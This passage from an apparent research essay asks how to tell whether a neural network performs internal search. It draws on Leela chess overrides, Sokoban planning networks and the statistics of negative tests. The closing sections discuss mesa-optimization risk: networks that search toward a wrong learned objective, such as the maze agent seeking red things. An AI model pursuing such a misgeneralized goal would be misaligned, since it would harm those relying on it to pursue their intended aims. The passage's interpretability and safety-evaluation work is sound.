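The second experiment set to zero the single attention weight in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, it had a larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

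This still leaves open whether look-ahead had put the correct move on top. To test that, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move was still on top after layer 13. Removing the single weight displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for the other 4,095 weights. Removing a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are minimums, because the information can take other routes. Even so, the correct move stayed on top after both removals in more than half of the puzzles, so a simple preference for checks and captures may have been enough in many of them.

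In the third experiment, probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Probes on a randomly initialized copy of Leela also did worse on the forgotten puzzles. That copy has learned nothing about chess, so at least part of the gap probably comes from the moves in forgotten puzzles being harder to predict, not from weaker look-ahead.

The results show look-ahead, but not search in the strict sense. Leela represents and uses a later move in the correct line, but it may never compare that line with the quiet move it finally chooses. Cruz found some evidence that Leela considers several lines, but in other puzzles.

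Leela's value output gives mixed evidence that the network had solved these positions. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's own choice. But its average winning probability for the puzzle position is only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. A network that had calculated a win would likely give a higher estimate.

Sandmann and colleagues explain this by saying that the value output learns to predict how games turn out when a player like Leela continues them. They averaged the estimated winning probabilities after every legal move, weighting each by how likely Leela was to play that move, and got 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. A winning move therefore raises the estimate only to the extent that Leela is likely to play it. This may also explain some of the low estimates on composed problems.

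### A late shift towards safe play

Since the lost solutions are mostly sacrifices and the replacements mostly quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used the handwritten scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, for things such as king safety and threats. If c(s) is the score of position s on one of these terms, a layer's preference for that term is

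Σ π(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to move m. For example, a layer that gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 10 has a preference of 11 points.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers put more weight on making threats and exposing the opponent's king, while later layers put more on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

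To test whether this shift causes the override, the researchers steered the network. For each term, they calculated how to change a layer's activations so that the final output would favour that term more or less, then made the same change at every square. The best setting reduced the weight on stopping the opponent's threats, with the change applied after layer 13. On ordinary puzzles not used to choose the setting, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. At a fixed strength, the steered network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

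They then applied this setting to the large set of forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it, and it recovered 71.7% of them. Random changes of the same size improved the solve rate on ordinary puzzles much less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but with steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggression, so a network that plays more aggressively will solve more of them for reasons besides undoing the override.

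Steering may simply make Leela choose more checks, captures and sacrifices, since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions start with one of these. Sandmann and colleagues found that terms more closely tied to such moves tended to work better for steering. But three of the four safety terms, all except the safety of the player's own king, worked clearly better than expected from this connection.

Steering at a much earlier layer gives more direct evidence of an override. When the researchers steered the network after layer 2 to put more weight on exposing the opponent's king, it recovered 240 of the forgotten ordinary puzzles. The correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The early change therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the final layer's effect.

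Stockfish's terms only approximate whatever Leela represents, and the researchers did not trace how the final layers implement the preference. Their causal experiments cover one network, but they found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, including smaller ones with ten layers. Similar overrides occur in language models. Halawi and colleagues found in 2024 that a model shown false examples can have the right answer in its intermediate layers and lose it in later ones.

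### What training would have asked for

Leela learns to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles, so its final output could be correct by the standard of its training even when it doesn't solve the puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search on every puzzle with the settings that had produced Leela's training data.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
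| Search visits to the correct move, average | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Probability of the correct move after layer 13, median | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability of the correct move in the final output, median | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles where layer 13 matches the search better than the final output | 77.5% | 7.3% |

If the forgotten puzzles had appeared in training, the training target would have put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the override is a failure by the standard of Leela's own training. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never appeared in training, and that Leela applies a preference that works in ordinary games but fails in these rare positions.

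The table also shows that the override on forgotten puzzles is usually modest. The correct move's probability typically falls from 26% to 16%, which is enough for another move to overtake it. On solved puzzles, the last layer greatly strengthens the correct move. Overall, the layer adds about 600 rating points to Leela's playing strength.

The full engine usually corrects the mistake. When it searches 800 positions, it plays the correct first move in 97.8% of forgotten puzzles. When it searches eight, it does so in 53.7%, or in 75.3% if it takes its move probabilities from layer 13. The gain from searching more positions comes from the external search, not from the network itself.

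### Running the two tests before the output

Overrides in the late layers can hide a gain from extra computation. Suppose the middle layers of a recurrent network find the solution to 60% of hard problems after 5 steps and 80% after 10. The late layers keep nine out of ten of the solutions found by step 5 but override all those found later. The final output is then right 54% of the time at both step counts, even though the search has improved. This is plausible because problems that need more steps may also have more unusual solutions. Overrides can also hide extrapolation to harder problems, where the right answers may look unlike the right answers in training.

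Sandmann and colleagues compared readouts from different depths within one ordinary forward pass of Leela. They did not test its intermediate layers for gains from extra computation or for extrapolation to harder problems, and Leela can't take extra steps or play on a larger board.

The closest work is on Sokoban. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues both decoded internal plans and found that they improved with extra thinking steps. Bush and colleagues found this improvement at all three layers.

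Bush and colleagues also built levels in which pushing a nearby box onto a target blocks the only entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The network solved at least half of these levels without thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three thinking steps to solve half when it was 14 squares long. In examples with the longest corridor, the plan after one thinking step still included the push that blocks the entrance. This looks like a search that needs time to reach the end of the corridor.

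The evidence for extrapolation consists of individual examples. Bush and colleagues show five levels with five or six boxes where a network trained on levels with four boxes formed plans connecting boxes to targets. They give no success rate for these plans. The network also formed plans in levels without a player, but in some cases lost them after many steps.

Internal readings can also trace a failure to the planning itself rather than the output layer. On a 40×40 level that the Sokoban network failed, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Strengthening the weights that maintain the plan helped here too, but doing so too much left the plan stuck in a loop.

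Nobody seems to have measured how often an intermediate layer solves problems beyond the training range that the final output gets wrong. Testers should choose the layer on one set of problems and measure its accuracy on another, as they should when choosing the step in a recurrent network. A negative result would still be hard to interpret, because a layer can hold the right answer in a form that the output head cannot read.

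## How much a missing signature should lower belief in search

Late overrides, untrained positions, fixed-size output layers and the other causes all lower the chance that a network that searches will show the signature. In medicine, this chance is called the sensitivity of a test, and doctors use it to work out how much a negative result should reassure a patient. The same calculation can be used to work out how much a missing signature should lower belief that a network searches.

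### The value of a negative result

Let s be the sensitivity of one of the two behavioural tests. The test's specificity, c, is the chance that a network which does not search lacks the signature. A negative result then has probability 1 − s if the network searches and c if it does not. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of search after a negative result = odds before × (1 − s)/c

The fraction is the likelihood ratio of a negative result. A ratio of 1 leaves belief in search unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 almost rules it out.

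Nobody has measured s or c for these tests, so the values below are illustrative. For a recurrent network trained with varied numbers of steps, suppose s is 0.8 and c is 0.9. If 50 out of 100 such networks search, 10 of those 50 test negative, along with 45 of the other 50. A network that tests negative therefore has a 10 in 55 (18%) chance of searching.

For a transformer tested at positions it never trained on, s might be 0.1 and c 0.95. Almost every network fails this test, whether it searches or not, so failing it lowers belief in search only from 50% to 49%. For a one-pass network in the compute-gain test, s is 0 and c is 1, because running the network again cannot change its answer. The ratio is then exactly 1, so belief stays at 50%.

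| Network | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent, trained at varied depths | 0.22 | 2.4% | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| Transformer, untrained positions | 0.95 | 9.5% | 48.6% | 89.5% |
| One-pass network, compute-gain test | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The starting belief matters a lot. Someone who thinks that training under a tight compute budget mostly produces heuristics might start at 10%. Someone who starts at 90% should still think search is more likely than not, even after the best of these tests comes out negative.

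Specificity can be low because some networks handle larger problems without searching. One example is the transformer that learned a grid's coordinates and could compare distant points as easily as near ones. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes another possible case, a transformer that predicts shortest paths from distances between learned representations of the edges instead of working through the graph layer by layer. If enough non-searching networks pass the extrapolation test this way, failing it becomes slight evidence for search. With s at 0.1 and c at 0.8, a failure raises belief in search from 50% to 53%.

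### Why two missing signatures may count as one

A tester who finds neither signature can multiply the two likelihood ratios only if missing one signature doesn't make missing the other more likely, both among networks that search and among networks that don't.

Suppose each test has a sensitivity of 0.5 and perfect specificity. Starting from 50%, one missing signature lowers belief to 33%. If the failures are independent, a quarter of searching networks lack both signatures, and belief falls to 20%. If a single cause hides both, every searching network that lacks one also lacks the other, so the second result adds nothing and belief stays at 33%. For cases in between, the share of searching networks that lack both is

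0.25 + 0.25ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. A correlation of 0.5 gives a belief of 27%.

Several of the causes in earlier sections can hide both signatures. If a recurrent network's step rule works only near its training depth, extra steps do not help, even on larger problems that need them. A late layer that replaces unusual answers can hide both a gain from extra computation and success on harder problems. Pacing, however, mainly affects the compute-gain test, and untrained positions mainly affect the extrapolation test.

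Updating on one result at a time is safer. After a negative compute-gain test, the tester needs to know the extrapolation test's sensitivity among searching networks that failed the first test. If that sensitivity is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the second negative result lowers belief only from 33% to 31%. With Leela, nobody can add steps or enlarge the board, so the two missing signatures provide no evidence.

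### What the known cases can and cannot tell us

The best way to estimate sensitivity would be to run both tests on many networks whose internal workings researchers already understand. The networks from earlier sections are the closest substitute:

| Network | What researchers found inside | More computation | Larger or harder problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban, DRC(3,3) | Plan, at least partly search | Solves about 5% more medium levels | 3.5% worse with seven boxes; solves some larger boards with a new readout |
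| Sokoban, DRC(1,9) | Plan | Solves 0.8% more medium levels | Unknown |
| Sokoban, 24-block ResNet | Plan (preliminary) | Test impossible | Larger boards impossible |
| Leela | Look-ahead, some signs of several lines | Test impossible | Larger boards impossible; finds the first move in just over half of composed problems |
| Path-merging transformer, trained up to 12 steps | Search | Test impossible | Solves 13 and 14 steps, nothing beyond |
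| Tree-climbing transformer | Look-ahead along one line | Test impossible | Unknown |
| Stan | Stored maze, route-finding not traced | Test impossible | Fails on longer lists of connections |
| Recurrent maze network with recall | Close to dead-end filling, no search | Solves larger mazes | Solves mazes up to 201×201 |
| Looped connectivity network | Spreading of connections, no search | Improves, then gets worse | Depends on the number of loops |

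The recurrent maze network passes both tests without searching in the strict sense, so false positives occur as well as false negatives. There are far too few cases to calculate a sensitivity. The path-merging network is the clearest example of search, but the compute-gain test can't be run on it. DRC(3,3) does pass that test, but one pass in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any sensitivity from 2.5% to 100%.

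The middle column also depends on the researchers' tools. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the Sokoban player's planned movements through a probe, they could change its action in 20.7% of cases, even counting an edit as a success if any alternative direction worked. When they later edited the channels that store these movements in the same network, they could change its action in 53.2% of cases. The probes had partly relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

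A researcher may want to know whether a network proposes candidate solutions, but the experiment tests only whether it proposes them in a form the chosen method can detect (NicholasKees and janus, 2022, *Searching for Search*). A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the network proposes none, and some networks that researchers have classified as not searching may search after all.

The way networks were selected for the table also distorts it. Before anyone decoded the DRC's plan, Guez and colleagues had reported that the network benefits from thinking time, and this was part of what made it interesting to study. Medical statisticians call this kind of distortion verification bias. If doctors send mostly patients with positive test results for a definitive examination, they seldom discover the cases that the test missed, and the test looks more sensitive than it is.

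Suppose 100 networks search and 100 do not, and a test has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.9. Researchers look inside 80% of the networks that show the signature but only 10% of those that lack it:

| | Show the signature | Examined | Lack the signature | Examined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching networks | 30 | 24 | 70 | 7 |
| Other networks | 10 | 8 | 90 | 9 |

Among the examined networks, sensitivity appears to be 24/31 (77%) and specificity 9/17 (53%). A tester who used these figures would lower a 50% belief in search to 30% after a negative result, but with the true figures it should fall only to 44%.

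If the tester knew the examination rates, they could correct for the bias by counting each examined negative ten times and each examined positive 1.25 times. But researchers rarely publish how many networks they tested and then set aside. Several transformers in the table were also included without first showing either signature, so even the size of the bias is hard to guess.

### Negative results in medicine and psychology

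*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) discusses this problem in medicine. It criticizes the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if a clinically worthwhile difference existed, yet its researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

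At the usual threshold, a trial of two equally effective treatments also has a 5% chance of a significant result. This trial's negative result therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95, or 1, the same as for a one-pass network in the compute-gain test.

Medical researchers can often solve this problem by studying more patients. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five were significant on their own, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in mortality. More test problems help much less with networks, because chance rarely hides a signature. Stan, for example, would still fail on longer mazes if a tester gave it a million of them.

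The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2009 that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" should not be taken literally, and that absence of evidence is typically only weak evidence of absence. If seeing a signature would raise belief in search, then not seeing it must lower that belief at least slightly. The slogan can also be read to mean that absence is typically not objective evidence. This reading also fits networks, because two reasonable testers could put the sensitivity of the same test at 0.1 and 0.8 and have no data to show who is right.

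The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses a different standard, severity, which does not require a starting belief. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, say that a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. For the hypothesis that a network does not search, the severity of a missing signature is the test's sensitivity, which is 0.8, 0.1 and 0 in the three cases above.

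Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, also uses severity to work out how large an effect a non-significant result can rule out. If thinking steps allowed DRC(1,9) to solve 58 new levels out of 1,000 but made it fail 50 that it had solved before, the net gain would be eight levels, with a standard error of about ten. A true gain of 50 levels would almost certainly have produced a result above eight, so this result would be strong evidence that the gain is below five percentage points. It would be poor evidence that the gain is below one point, because a true gain of ten levels would have produced a result above eight only 58% of the time.

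Even a severe test of whether a network gains from extra computation is not a severe test of whether it plans. Mayo treats the step from a statistical measurement to a substantive claim as a separate source of error. DRC(1,9) shows why, since it gains almost nothing from extra computation but has a plan that researchers can read and edit.

Mayo has two objections to relying on likelihood ratios alone. One is that the two hypotheses may not cover all the possibilities. A single white swan is infinitely stronger evidence for "90% of swans are white" than for "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the 90% claim. Similarly, a network that does not search may have memorized its answers, or it may run some other iterative procedure. Suppose the compute-gain signature appears in 80% of searching networks, 5% of memorizing ones and 70% of iterative ones, and that half of the non-searching networks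 are of each kind:

| Alternatives to search | Belief if the signature appears | Belief if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization only | 94% | 17% |
| Memorization and other iterative procedures | 68% | 24% |

Leaving out the iterative procedures makes both results look more informative than they are, particularly the positive one.

The other objection is that a likelihood ratio can ignore how the tester obtained the data. A tester who tries ten step counts and reports any gain has ten chances of a false alarm. If the attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The calculation in this section accounts for this only if s and c describe the whole procedure, including all ten attempts.

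Trying more step counts can still make a negative result more informative, because a network may benefit from only a narrow range of them. If the ten attempts raise sensitivity from 0.3 to 0.8, a negative result lowers a 50% belief in search to 25%, despite the lower specificity. A negative result from a single attempt lowers it only to 42%.

Developmental psychologists have more experience with systematic obstacles like the ones that affect networks. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies their distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Infants may drop their toys because they have poor motor control, not because they don't know that objects fall. When psychologists showed infants objects that seemed to float, the infants stared at them longer, as if surprised.

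A fairer test can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech. To avoid this problem, researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

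Firestone's examples of machines come mainly from image recognition, but both outcomes also occur with search. The Sokoban network could solve some larger boards once it had a readout that accepted them. The two-layer transformers that Ye and colleagues trained on random graphs are more like the Nim case. They failed on two chains of ten vertices, and their limited depth does not explain the failure, because two layers are enough for that problem.

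A fair test must not supply the ability it tests for. A powerful new readout, for example, could learn to plan on its own, which would make the test less specific. Taufeeque and colleagues used a readout that was a simple combination of predictions about the next move, so it is unlikely to have done the planning.

### Is generality part of the definition?

So far, success on larger problems has counted only as evidence of search. Some alignment researchers make generality part of the definition. They count a process as search only if it can take any problem from a broad class and return a good solution. Similarly, Knutson and colleagues hold that a network has learned an algorithm only if its procedure scales to harder problems.

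Hubinger et al. and Taufeeque et al. instead define search by its internal structure, so a search that works only on small problems still counts.

Which results count as false negatives depends on how search is defined. Saparov and colleagues traced path merging in a transformer that could not go beyond 14 steps. Its failure at 15 steps is a false negative under the structural definition, but it may be a true negative if search has to be general.

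Requiring generality still leaves some false negatives, because a general procedure can be hidden behind an output layer that accepts only one board size. The Sokoban network is a borderline case. Its plans fade on long routes, but it solved a 40×40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend its paths. It is unclear whether its procedure was already general before that change.

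The structural definition can also be hard to apply. NicholasKees and janus point out that a search may never represent complete candidate solutions. A chess player can search over threats that any good plan must deal with, and a researcher looking for rival sequences of moves would miss this. NicholasKees and janus consider general-purpose search the most concerning kind and expect it to be retargetable, meaning that the search takes its goal as an input rather than having it built in. If so, another useful test would be to change the goal while keeping the problem the same size.

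*Clarifying mesa-optimization* rejects a sharp boundary between search and heuristics. It predicts that networks trained on problems such as mazes will use varied heuristics instead of applying the same step repeatedly. Both behavioural tests would then often miss search, since extra computation helps most when a network can repeat a useful step. Path merging counts against this prediction, because the network that uses it repeats much the same operation from layer to layer. However, the essay doubts that findings from toy networks will carry over to larger ones.

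The choice of definition matters for the risk from mesa-optimization because the two views focus on different dangers. Someone interested in general search worries about a system that can pursue its own objective in unfamiliar and complicated situations, so for them, failure on larger problems is reassuring in itself. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* reaches a similar conclusion without using that definition, because it considers long-term planning the ability that most increases the chance of catastrophe, and planning how to push boxes in Sokoban is far from that.

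On the structural view, even a short-range search can pursue the wrong objective. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, the agent that seeks red things can go wrong once the doors are blue, even in a maze no larger than those in training. An agent could therefore fail the extrapolation test completely and still be very good at reaching the wrong object.

The Sokoban network has a harmless mismatch of this kind. Training penalizes every step, but the strength of a planned path does not reflect its length.

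### Which checks to run first

A negative result can be useful even when it barely changes belief. Brewer notes in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that researchers who study the distant past use absence of evidence even though they often had little reason to expect any. Brewer argues that this is justified because it gives them a place to start investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions connected with the main one. For a network, these include the assumptions that it can read the larger input and that its readout can report the answer.

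A searching network shows the extrapolation signature only if every part of the process works, so sensitivity is roughly a product:

s = P(encoding) × P(enough steps) × P(step rule) × P(stable state) × P(readout)

Each factor is the chance that a part works, given that the earlier ones do. For the transformer with untrained positions, suppose the encoding works with probability 0.15 and each of the other four parts with probability 0.9. Sensitivity is then 0.15 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.10. A perfect readout would raise it only to 0.11, but raising the encoding's probability to 0.95 would raise it to 0.62. A negative result would then lower a 50% belief to 28%, compared with 49% for the original encoding.

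The tester should therefore begin with the part most likely to fail. Which part that is varies between networks, but a reasonable order, from the largest probable improvement to the smallest, is:

1. Remove anything that makes a positive result impossible, such as a readout that accepts only one size of input. Until then, sensitivity is zero and no other improvement to the test matters.
2. If the test remains impossible, as the compute-gain test does for one-pass networks, look inside the network instead. Find a candidate plan and edit or erase it. In DRC(3,3), erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. This takes much more work than a behavioural test, but it can detect planning where that test cannot.
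3. Keep larger problems within the positions the network trained on, especially if it uses learned absolute codes.
4. Try a range of step counts, choosing the best on a separate set of problems, because a correct answer can appear at a step other than the normal stopping point.
5. Check single steps from correct intermediate states of a large problem. This ranks lower because the tester has to know which activations hold the state.
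6. Read answers from the intermediate layers, in case a late layer overrides a correct one.
7. For the compute-gain test, use problems that the network does not already solve, and count how often it paces. This can move up to first place if the original test problems left almost no room for improvement.

Retraining the network with better position encodings or varied step counts could raise sensitivity more than most of these checks do, but the retrained network may search even if the original did not.
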